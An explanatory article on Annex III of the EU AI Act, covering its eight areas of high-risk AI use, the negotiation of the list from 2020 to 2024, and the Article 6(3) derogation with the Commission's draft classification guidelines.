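# Annex III of the EU AI Act: the list of high-risk uses of AI

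## What Annex III lists and what follows from being on it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended it two years later. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits those in the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems are the next tier, and companies may sell and use them subject to a long set of requirements. A lighter tier carries transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most AI systems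 fall into none of these groups. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the rules for them depend on their capabilities.

Annex III of the Act lists specific uses of AI in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement. A system built for one of those uses is in principle high-risk. Most of the resulting duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system professionally. These duties start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027.

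### Two routes to the high-risk label

Annex III is one of two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the official wording of both. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, counts 20 such laws in *High-risk AI systems*, including those on toys, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI component in a surgical robot is a typical case. Machinery used to be covered too, but the AI Omnibus moved the machinery regulation to a different section of Annex I. Most of the AI Act therefore no longer applies to machinery directly, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

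Under Article 6(2), an AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, even if no regulated product is involved. A few of the listed uses concern physical safety, but most concern decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a visa. Some systems also qualify as high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products. If the relevant product law is listed in Section A of Annex I, the provider of such a system follows that law's assessment procedure, as the European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026.

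### The eight areas

A system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of the eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of Article 6, describe the list of use cases as exhaustive and say that most systems in the eight areas are not on it. The list has 25 use cases if critical infrastructure counts as one. The Commission has also published examples for every area on its AI Act Service Desk, on pages from *Biometrics* to *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

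| Area | Listed use cases | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | (a) remote biometric identification; (b) biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes; (c) emotion recognition | Comparing stadium camera footage with a face database after an incident | One-to-one identity verification, such as unlocking a phone with a face |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Forecasting electricity demand |
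| 3. Education and vocational training | (a) deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions; (b) evaluating learning outcomes; (c) assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access; (d) detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Proposing grades for exams that count towards a final mark | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| 4. Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment | (a) recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements; (b) decisions on terms of work, promotion or termination, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers | Ranking CVs for a recruiter | Helping a candidate tailor a CV |
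| 5. Essential private and public services and benefits | (a) eligibility for essential public benefits and services; (b) creditworthiness and credit scores of natural persons, except for fraud detection; (c) risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance; (d) classifying emergency calls, dispatching responders and triaging emergency patients | Scoring a mortgage applicant | Scoring companies from their balance sheets |
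| 6. Law enforcement | (a) a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime; (b) polygraphs and similar tools; (c) reliability of evidence; (d) risk of offending or reoffending, not solely on the basis of profiling; (e) profiling during detection, investigation or prosecution | Estimating a prisoner's risk of reoffending for a parole decision | Forecasting burglaries by neighbourhood |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | (a) polygraphs and similar tools; (b) security, irregular-migration or health risks that a person poses; (c) examining asylum, visa and residence applications and related complaints; (d) detecting, recognising or identifying people | Ranking visa applicants by predicted risk of overstaying | Verifying travel documents, for point (d) |
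| 8. Justice and democratic processes | (a) helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law, or similar use in alternative dispute resolution; (b) influencing elections, referendums or voting behaviour | Drafting the reasoning of a judgment | Scheduling campaign rallies and volunteers |

The difficult word in the biometrics entry is "remote", which the European Commission takes to mean that people do not actively take part in the identification. On that reading, face recognition that looks for banned fans at a stadium gate is not on the list, because visitors step up to the camera to get in, but ceiling cameras in the same stadium are on it once somebody compares their footage with a database. The Commission reads point 1(b), on biometric categorisation, narrowly. It excludes a system that guesses customers' gender, because gender is not among the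 special categories of data in Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A court might well disagree, because Annex III says "sensitive or protected", and sex and age are both protected grounds in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers an AI system only if it is a "safety component", a term legislators redefined in 2026. A safety component must fulfil a safety function. According to recital 7 of the AI Omnibus, a system does this if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety, or to property. Systems used only for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety do not qualify. A system also does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated product.

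The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* mostly fit this. A fire alarm controller in a data centre is on the list, but a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not. Software used only for security is also excluded, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, highlights the distinction between a safety component and a cybersecurity component. The electricity examples are muddled. The Commission includes anomaly detection in grid data when it supports decisions about load distribution or grid stability, but excludes it when a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to the decision. A grid operator would probably struggle to tell these two cases apart.

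In schools and employment, whether a tool is high-risk depends largely on who receives its output. Under the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a placement tool that recommends a course level to teachers is high-risk, but a tool that recommends courses to a pupil choosing among them is not. A language app that someone uses of their own accord is not high-risk either. A learning assistant that mainly gives feedback is high-risk if teachers also use its reports when they set final grades. The European Commission's *Employment* applies the same reasoning to job search. Software that ranks vacancies for a candidate is not high-risk as long as only the candidate controls it and sees the results, but an employment agency's system for matching jobseekers to vacancies is. Point 4(b) extends well beyond ordinary employment. The Commission includes a ride-hailing platform that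 adjusts drivers' pay by their ratings, and a tutoring platform that suspends self-employed teachers whose scores drop, on the ground that losing the account effectively ends the working relationship.

Area 5 covers both public and private services. Credit scoring is listed only when it concerns natural persons, so a system that rates companies is not covered. The European Commission also excludes scoring an owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. According to the Commission's *Essential Services*, an agency's system for scoring consumers is high-risk even if the agency sells the scores to landlords or phone companies. In health insurance, setting the premium is a listed use, but deciding whether to pay a claim is not. The Commission concedes that claims decisions may affect how people benefit from their insurance, but point 5(c) covers only risk assessment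 and pricing.

Whether a police or border system counts as high-risk mostly depends on whether its output concerns an identifiable person. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* excludes crime maps, gunshot detectors and number plate readers. It includes software that estimates how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in, even though the software is meant to protect the victim. At the border, the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* excludes forecasts of migration flows but includes the same statistics once an authority applies them to a named traveller. Annex III exempts the verification of travel documents from point 7(d), but a tool that looks for forged documents while an official examines a visa or asylum application falls under point 7(c).

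An election-related system is on the list only if it is meant to influence voters and people are directly exposed to its output. The second condition also appears in the European Commission's *Recital 62*. Targeted political advertising and voting advice tools meet both conditions. A program that drafts slogans for party staff does not, and neither does an ordinary social media feed, even though the Commission accepts that such feeds can shape political opinions. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), an organisation that works on election integrity, welcomes the clarity but wants a wider reading. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) argues that voter analytics of the Cambridge Analytica kind belong on the list whenever their results feed directly into messages to voters. That seems to describe how campaigns work, but it is difficult to reconcile with the exception for output that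 voters never see.

### Intended purpose

All these distinctions depend on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission calls the only relevant determinant. The Commission means the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Being capable of a listed use is not enough to make a system high-risk. For example, a system that spots people in the sea is outside area 7 if its alerts go only to rescue coordinators, but a system with the same cameras and perhaps the same code is inside it if the alerts go to a border patrol. The provider has to settle the question before putting the system on the market, so a product that nobody has used yet can already be high-risk.

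This gives companies considerable control over their own classification, and the Commission has tried to stop them from using it to avoid the high-risk label. When several components together serve a listed purpose, the Commission assesses them as one system, including chains of AI agents that act in concert. In one of its migration examples, an AI module produces only aggregate statistics on overstays, and a conventional rules engine, which is not AI, applies them to individual travellers. The combination is high-risk even though neither part is on its own. Use cases that concern public authorities also cover private firms acting on their behalf, so an authority cannot avoid the classification by outsourcing.

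According to the Commission, a system is not generally exempt because it only advises and a person decides, though many companies will want to argue that it is. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, and Article 14 already requires human oversight of every high-risk system. The CV-ranking tool stays on the list even though recruiters can ignore its ranking. A reviewer's role can matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some listed systems with minor tasks, but adding a reviewer is not enough to qualify.

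High-risk systems can be put on the market if they meet the Act's requirements, but being listed in Annex III does not make a use legal. For example, the annex covers biometric uses only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law" (as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*), so anyone who wants to run a remote identification system needs a legal basis from elsewhere. Similarly, a tool for targeting political advertisements that fully complies with the Act must still follow the EU's separate regulation on political advertising.

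### The border with prohibited practices

Emotion recognition can be banned, high-risk or neither. Article 5 of the Act prohibits it in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety uses. Elsewhere it is high-risk under point 1(c). The European Commission confirms that a call centre has a high-risk system if it analyses customers' voices for anger. The company would break the law if it used the same software to measure how cheerful its own staff sound. A smartwatch that tracks its owner's mood is also high-risk, even if only the owner sees the result.

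The definition of emotion excludes physical states such as fatigue and pain, so a car system that detects when a driver is drowsy is not recognising emotions. Counting how often a newsreader smiles is not emotion recognition either, because a smile is a visible expression and the system infers nothing from it.

Predictive policing is similarly divided between banned and high-risk systems. Article 5(1)(d) bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest solely on personality traits or on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour or reliability. If the assessment also uses verifiable facts linked to criminal activity, the system is high-risk instead. Parole tools clearly fall outside the ban, since a court has already convicted the person. The European Commission also considers lawful a system that searches for suspects when a child goes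 missing by analysing the movements and past offences of registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood, because past crimes and other verifiable facts support the inference. These examples do not show how much evidence is enough for a prediction to no longer rest "solely" on profiling or personality traits.

### Duties and fines

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The provider must manage risks over the system's whole life (Article 9), govern its data and examine them for bias (10), write technical documentation (11), build in automatic logs (12), give deployers usable instructions (13), make human oversight possible (14) and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). *High-Risk AI Systems*, by the software firm INNOQ, notes that the provider must also declare the relevant metrics for this last requirement in the documentation.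 The provider must also have a quality management system and monitor the AI system after sale. The European Parliament and Council have now opened a simplified version of the quality management system to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

Before selling a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. In areas 2 to 8 this is a self-assessment, so no outside body has to examine a CV-ranking or asylum tool before it reaches the market. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the notified body's role goes to the market surveillance authority,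 the public body that checks compliance with the Act. Because the standards are late, self-assessment may rarely be possible for biometric systems at first.

The provider then registers the system in an EU database. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems must also register their use.

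Deployers have fewer obligations. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and make sure any input data they control are relevant. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must inform those people.

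Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for consumer credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover an ordinary company that buys a CV-ranking tool, and systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm could come to them, who will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

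Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case. Each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so the consequences are least certain in policing, migration and public benefits, where most deployers are public authorities.

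## How the list was negotiated, 2020 to 2024

The European Commission's first plan for regulating high-risk AI, in its White Paper of February 2020, proposed a two-part test instead of a list of uses. An AI application would count as high-risk only if significant risks were likely in its sector and the particular use was also risky. The Commission planned to list the sectors exhaustively, and suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security.

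The second part of the test was meant to exempt harmless software in risky sectors. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system, in which a flaw would not normally do enough damage to justify legislation. The Commission suggested judging a use by its impact on people, for example whether it had legal or similarly significant effects, whether it could injure or kill someone, and whether people could reasonably avoid its effects.

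The Commission proposed treating some uses as high-risk in every sector, and named recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights, remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. It classified these by use alone, as Annex III later did.

The Scottish Government's response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, called the test clear but warned that it might be too simple for complex cases. The think tank cep's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that companies could not know how the rules would apply to them until the Commission explained when a risk was "significant", a word that caused problems again three years later.

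### The proposal of April 2021

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it replaced the two-part test with Annex III. Any system intended for a listed use was high-risk, without exception. Legislators would decide in advance which uses were high-risk, so a provider only had to check whether its system's intended use was on the list. But a system with a trivial role in a listed use might be subject to the full set of duties.

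The proposal had 21 use cases, compared with 25 today by the same count. Seven concerned the police and four concerned migration and borders, together more than half of the list. Healthcare, the first sector named in the White Paper, did not become an area of its own. AI in medical devices came under the route for regulated products instead, and the use case in the annex closest to healthcare was dispatching emergency services.

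The proposal then went to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and to the European Parliament. Each adopted its own version before they negotiated a common text. The table tracks the uses that changed most.

| Use | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health insurance | Not listed | Risk assessment and pricing | Decisions on eligibility | Risk assessment and pricing |
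| Safety of critical digital infrastructure | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Police crime analytics | Listed | Deleted | Listed | Not listed |
| Police detection of deepfakes | Listed | Deleted | Deleted | Not listed |
| Verification of travel documents | Listed | Deleted | Listed | Excluded from point 7(d) |
| Predicting whether a person will offend | Listed | Listed | Banned | Partly banned, otherwise listed |
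| Forecasting migration trends | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Monitoring students during tests | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Influencing elections and voters | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Recommender systems of very large social media platforms | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

### Infrastructure, insurance and credit

Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, wrote the Council's first, partial draft after 18 member states had sent in comments. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) contains that draft, which added digital infrastructure, the control of emissions and pollution, and insurance to the list. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers adopted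 as their common position on 6 December 2022, left out emissions and pollution, narrowed the insurance entry, and covered only safety components of *critical* digital infrastructure. Parliament also wanted to add these components, and tried to extend the entry on road traffic to rail and air, unless other EU law already regulated them. The final text includes digital infrastructure but not rail or air traffic.

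Insurance was more contentious. The Slovenian draft had covered AI for "insurance purposes" in general. According to the payments and finance news site PYMNTS, governments argued over which insurance applications to include, and a late change left only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. In a 2022 statement, *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list*, the European industry federation Insurance Europe still objected that the Council had added insurance and digital infrastructure without an impact assessment. It argued that insurers already had strict supervisors and rules on conduct, data protection and fundamental rights, and that the Council should first have checked whether those rules were enough. It warned that the Act could otherwise duplicate them and hinder innovation without helping consumers.

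The procedural complaint seems fair, because one would expect an impact assessment to include evidence of a gap in the existing rules. The argument about supervision is weaker, because banks also have strict supervisors, yet the Commission had put credit scoring on the list from the start.

Parliament's version listed decisions on whether a person is eligible for life or health insurance. The final text uses the Council's wording but drops its exemption for small insurers that build systems for their own use. Insurers therefore failed to keep their sector off the list, although motor and home insurance are not on it. The Council's text had already left those out when Insurance Europe published its complaint, and the Council's covering note does not record who asked for this.

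The credit scoring entry changed in a similar way. The Commission's proposal exempted small providers that build a scoring system for their own use, and the Council kept a version of this. Parliament replaced it with an exemption for detecting financial fraud, which is in the final text and applies to firms of any size.

### Police and borders

The Council of the EU deleted three uses from the Commission's list, all involving public security. They were police detection of deepfakes, the verification of travel documents, and crime analytics, which meant searching large and unrelated data sets for hidden patterns or relationships concerning people. The Council did not explain the individual deletions in its covering note, but it gave a general argument for its changes on law enforcement. It said that police work has particular features, that authorities need an "appropriate level of flexibility"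 in using high-risk systems, and that sensitive operational data must remain confidential.

The European Parliament agreed only on deepfakes. It kept crime analytics and travel documents and added two border uses, identifying people and forecasting migration trends. It also extended the police and border entries to EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex. It moved predictions about individual offenders from the list to the Act's prohibitions. The ban would have covered assessments based on profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour.

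Parliament also wanted to ban emotion recognition at work, in education, and by police and border authorities. The Commission and the Council had treated the police and border uses as high-risk.

The final text makes all three deletions the governments wanted. It classifies emotion recognition by police and border authorities as high-risk rather than prohibiting it, and keeps a much narrower ban on crime prediction. Parliament secured the references to EU agencies and the entry on identifying people at borders, although that entry has an exception for travel documents. The final text omits Parliament's proposed entry on migration forecasting.

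The removal of crime analytics may matter less than it appears. Every version listed police profiling of individuals as a separate entry, so a tool that searches data sets and then evaluates a particular suspect can still be high-risk. A tool that finds patterns without evaluating anyone is harder to place on the list.

### Public services, elections and social media

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary shows that Parliament's additions went well beyond policing. In education, it added systems that assess which level of schooling suits a person and systems that watch for cheating in tests. For emergency services, it added systems that classify calls, and its amendments also cover patient triage. The final list includes all of these.

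Parliament was only partly successful on public benefits. The Council had narrowed the entry by inserting the word "essential", while Parliament wanted to name healthcare, housing, electricity, heating and internet access. The final wording keeps "essential" and names only healthcare from Parliament's list. Parliament also wanted to cover AI that helps administrative bodies interpret the law, in addition to AI used in courts and alternative dispute resolution, but the negotiators left out administrative bodies.

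Neither the Commission nor the Council had listed any use connected with elections, even though area 8 was called "Administration of justice and democratic processes" from the beginning. Parliament added the entry on influencing voters, along with the exception for output that voters do not see directly.

Parliament's other addition to area 8, which would have had a much larger reach, covered the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to select posts and videos made by other users. Parliament took its definition of these platforms from the Digital Services Act, which already set separate rules for them. The entry was dropped during the negotiations. It would have been the only one in Annex III to depend on the size of the company using the AI.

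### General-purpose AI

A list of intended uses does not fit a system that can be used for almost anything, so the Slovenian draft exempted general-purpose AI. Under a new article, such a system had no intended purpose, and selling it triggered none of the Act's requirements.

The Council of the EU abandoned that approach in 2022. Under its common position, a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use, alone or as a component, would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission would adapt those requirements to the technology in a later measure. Providers would be exempt if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses, but they had to do this in good faith and could not rely on it if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

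OpenAI argued against treating its models as high-risk in a September 2022 paper for EU officials. It accepted that GPT-3, the language model it was then selling, could be put to high-risk uses, but maintained that the model was not high-risk by itself. Annex III of the final Act is close to this position because it has no entry for general-purpose AI, though developers of general-purpose models have duties under a separate chapter. This does not show that OpenAI's paper changed the text, since the Commission had already made intended use the basis of the list in 2021.

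### The Council's exception

The idea that a listed system might not be high-risk came up in the Council in 2022, while Czechia was chairing it. Under an early draft, a listed system was high-risk if its output took effect without a human validating it. Otherwise, the classification depended on how much the output contributed to the human's decision. The Council soon dropped the validation test.

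Estonia supported its removal but objected to the draft's remaining exception, which exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Its objections, in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, are probably the most careful criticism of the exception from inside the negotiations. Estonia feared that the wording would exempt decision-support systems, which had produced some of the most problematic cases for fundamental rights even though a person formally took the decision.

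Estonia also pointed out that a provider has to classify its system before customers use it, even though whether an output is accessory depends on how they use it. A provider could write into its contracts that customers may use the output only as an accessory, and so appear to escape its obligations whatever customers did in practice. Estonia expected different interpretations and weak compliance, citing four years of experience with the GDPR, where uncertainty about scope had undermined enforcement.

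Estonia did not think Annex III should cover every tool used in connection with a listed decision. It argued that a program that corrects the grammar of a university's admission letter was outside the annex anyway, because the program does not determine who gets in. Estonia wanted an explicit list of exempt uses, perhaps in a separate annex that the Commission could update. If the Council insisted on the term "purely accessory", Estonia wanted the text to at least make clear that this was a limited exception.

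The Council's final position was closer to Estonia's fallback than to Estonia's main request. A listed system would be high-risk unless its output was purely accessory and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, the Commission would have to adopt binding implementing acts specifying when an output was purely accessory. Deloitte's *Key developments proposed for the EU AI Act* quotes a recital that describes such an output as having only "negligible or minor relevance" to the action or decision. Deloitte nevertheless expected classification to become harder, because previously a listed use had been enough to make a system high-risk.

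### Parliament's exception and the appeal against it

The European Parliament chose a different test, under which a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or, for critical infrastructure, to the environment. Under the Council's test, which started with the role of the output, a company selling a CV-ranking tool would have had difficulty calling the ranking accessory. Under Parliament's wording, it could at least have argued that the ranking was unlikely to harm anyone.

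Parliament combined this looser test with a stricter procedure. A provider that considered its system exempt had to notify the national authority and give its reasons, or notify a new EU AI Office if it intended the system for several countries. The authority then had three months to object. If it did not, the provider could go ahead, so the safeguard depended on authorities having enough staff to read the notifications. A provider that misclassified its system and began selling it before the three months were up could be fined.

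On 7 September 2023, 118 civil society organisations, including consumer associations and digital rights groups, called on legislators to drop both versions. Their appeal, published by AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International as *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), demanded a return to the Commission's original rule, under which every listed use was high-risk. The organisations objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They predicted that countries would interpret the exception differently and that authorities would lack the resources to check companies' assessments, so unscrupulous developers could avoid the rules and undercut responsible ones.

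The complaint about companies deciding for themselves fits the Council's text better than Parliament's. The signatories partly acknowledged this by describing the notification procedure in a note. They also blamed the exception on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" but cited no evidence. The Council's papers show that governments drafted and disputed the exception, but not whether companies had suggested it.

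### The final talks

In autumn 2023, negotiators worked on conditions, or filters, that would exempt a listed system. Hi-Network's *EU's AI Act* (2023) describes an October version that exempted, among others, systems with minimal influence on a decision's outcome. Parliament's legal service had criticised the exemptions, but the leading members of Parliament largely kept them, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*.

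News reports overstated the criticism's formal status by calling it a legal opinion. Schmalenberger asked Parliament for a copy under the EU's access-to-documents rules, as described in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023). Parliament replied that its legal service had not issued a formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. Parliament then published the non-paper.

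The Council and Parliament reached a political agreement in December 2023 (Madiega, 2024, *Artificial intelligence act*). Parliament approved the resulting text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The exception in Article 6(3) combines the two earlier tests. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm, which was Parliament's criterion, and must not materially influence the outcome of a decision, which is close to the Council's. It must also meet at least one of four specific conditions.

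The organisations behind the September appeal did not get the original rule back. The Act also omits Parliament's notification procedure, so a provider documents its own assessment and registers the system without waiting for an authority to object. Estonia's main request was partly met, because the four written conditions are more explicit than "purely accessory", but they still describe kinds of task rather than particular uses.

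A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and this limit on the exception addresses part of what the civil society groups feared. It covers much of the software they had used as examples, such as tools that evaluate jobseekers or consumers' creditworthiness, because evaluating a person from their data is usually profiling. Parliament had wanted guidelines on the exception six months before the Act entered into force, but the Commission published its draft almost two years after that date.

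## When a listed system is not high-risk: the Article 6(3) derogation

Article 6(3), the exception that survived the negotiations, takes some listed systems out of the high-risk category. Lawyers call such an exception a derogation, and the European Commission calls this one the filter mechanism. An exempt system is not subject to the duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. For example, its provider does not have to examine the data for bias under Article 10, and a public body that uses it does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment. Only systems that are high-risk because of Annex III can qualify, not those that are high-risk under the rules for regulated products.

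The test has four steps:

1. Annex III lists the use that the provider intends.
2. The system does not profile people.
3. The system meets at least one of four conditions, each of which describes a limited kind of task.
4. The provider documents its assessment before putting the system on the market, and registers the system in the EU database.

A university chatbot that answers general questions about entry requirements is not on the Annex III list, so its provider has nothing to document or register. The provider of a borderline product therefore has a reason to argue that the use is unlisted rather than listed but exempt.

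Article 6(3) is short, and most of the detail below comes from the Commission's draft guidelines. They were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission delayed them to consider more feedback, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June, then extended the deadline to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading.

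### The profiling bar

Profiling rules out the derogation, however minor the system's task. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements: the processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate personal aspects of someone. AI always meets the first, so a provider has to check the other two. An evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that scores consignments by route, container number and payment method does not carry out profiling, because it assesses goods rather than a person.

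Some of the Commission's other examples are harder to follow. One is a system that assigns pupils to public schools by home address, catchment area, available places and whether a sibling already attends, which the Commission treats as profiling. If the system only applies zoning rules, it is unclear which personal aspect it evaluates, or why an address calls for more judgement than an age. The draft's description also mentions "other personal characteristics", which may be why the Commission considers it profiling. Until the Commission explains this, providers of allocation software would be wise to assume that they cannot use the derogation.

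A system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the person the decision is about. In one example, an employer's system looks for hiring decisions that deviate from past patterns, which could qualify for the derogation, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Yet the Commission exempts a tool that follows each teacher's grading over time and flags sudden changes. The Commission seems to distinguish between judging people and checking their decisions. The difference is slight, since a head teacher could easily use the same flags to judge the teacher. In a similar example about benefits officials, the Commission specifies that the system must not evaluate staff performance, for instance for an annual appraisal.

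The derogation cannot exempt systems that profile people, so it can exempt few systems under some entries in the list. Point 6(e), for example, covers profiling by the police, so a system that does what that entry describes can never be exempt.

### The four conditions

Condition (a) covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task. Recital 53 of the Act gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. In the European Commission's example of a visa office, software may scan each file, convert it to text, put the pages into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It loses the derogation if it ranks or hides documents, comments on an applicant's credibility, or suggests what the official should do next. Software that spots incomplete forms so that the office can return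 them may also qualify.

Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. The Commission emphasizes the word "improve", which legislators chose over "review". The software may refine or verify the work but may not produce a materially different result, and its changes must not affect the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned. For instance, a teacher can run a finished exam paper through a program that points out grammatical mistakes and ambiguous questions, as long as the program does not change the difficulty or the core content. A system that checks an official's decision and proposes a substantially different one does not meet the condition.

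Condition (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. The teacher-grading tool is the standard example. A person must have finished the assessment first, and the system may only compare it with earlier ones. It must not derive criteria from those earlier decisions and use them to propose a new outcome. The comparison may lead to a change in the original assessment only after a proper human review. The Commission expects the reviewer to reconsider the material behind the first assessment along with the system's output, so the system has to explain the discrepancy, not just flag it.

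Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files. These come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it, and some tasks meet both conditions. The output may give an official general information but not a recommendation or an evaluation of the case. For example, the Commission considers it preparatory to supply a benefits official with the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, because the system does not analyse the individual case. But software that selects the provisions relevant to a particular claim presumably has to read the claim, and selecting the law is part of deciding. The Commission's reasoning best fits a tool that supplies the same references for every claim of a given type.

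### A university admissions tool

Suppose a company sells universities a tool that at first only sorts applications by the level applied for, such as undergraduate or graduate. Point 3(a) lists systems for determining admission, so the tool needs the derogation to avoid the high-risk label. It qualifies because applicants state the level themselves and the software puts each application into a predefined category without assessing anyone's suitability. The European Commission uses almost the same case to illustrate a narrow procedural task.

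The company then adds a function that labels applications as more or less useful for the admissions committee, and it loses the derogation as a result. The Commission specifically excludes such labels from condition (a) because they involve a value judgement and are likely to have a broader effect on the assessment. The company might try condition (d) instead, arguing that the labelling takes place before the committee meets. That should fail too, because the label evaluates the particular application and steers the committee's attention. Conditions (b) and (c) do not apply because nobody has assessed the applications yet. The label may amount to profiling if it reflects an applicant's grades or essay, but the tool is high-risk even if it does not.

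Finally, the company adds a prediction of how well each applicant would do on the course. This is profiling, because the software uses personal data to predict a person's performance. The system is therefore high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions or the company promises that an admissions officer will read every application.

The company might want to sell the three functions as separate products and claim the derogation for the sorter. The Commission assesses linked components or AI agents as one system, so the sorter can stay exempt only if it is separable from the other two functions and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence the decision. It is exempt when a university uses it alone, but it is part of a high-risk system if it passes each category of applicants to the predictor.

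The same university could also buy software that examines admissions decisions after the committee has made them. The Commission gives this as an example of condition (c), provided the software is used as a quality check and does not replace or influence the committee's assessment.

### Whether meeting a condition is enough

Article 6(3) begins with the general standard that a system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This standard "shall apply" where any of the four conditions is met. That could mean either that meeting one condition is enough, or that the provider must also show that its system satisfies the general standard.

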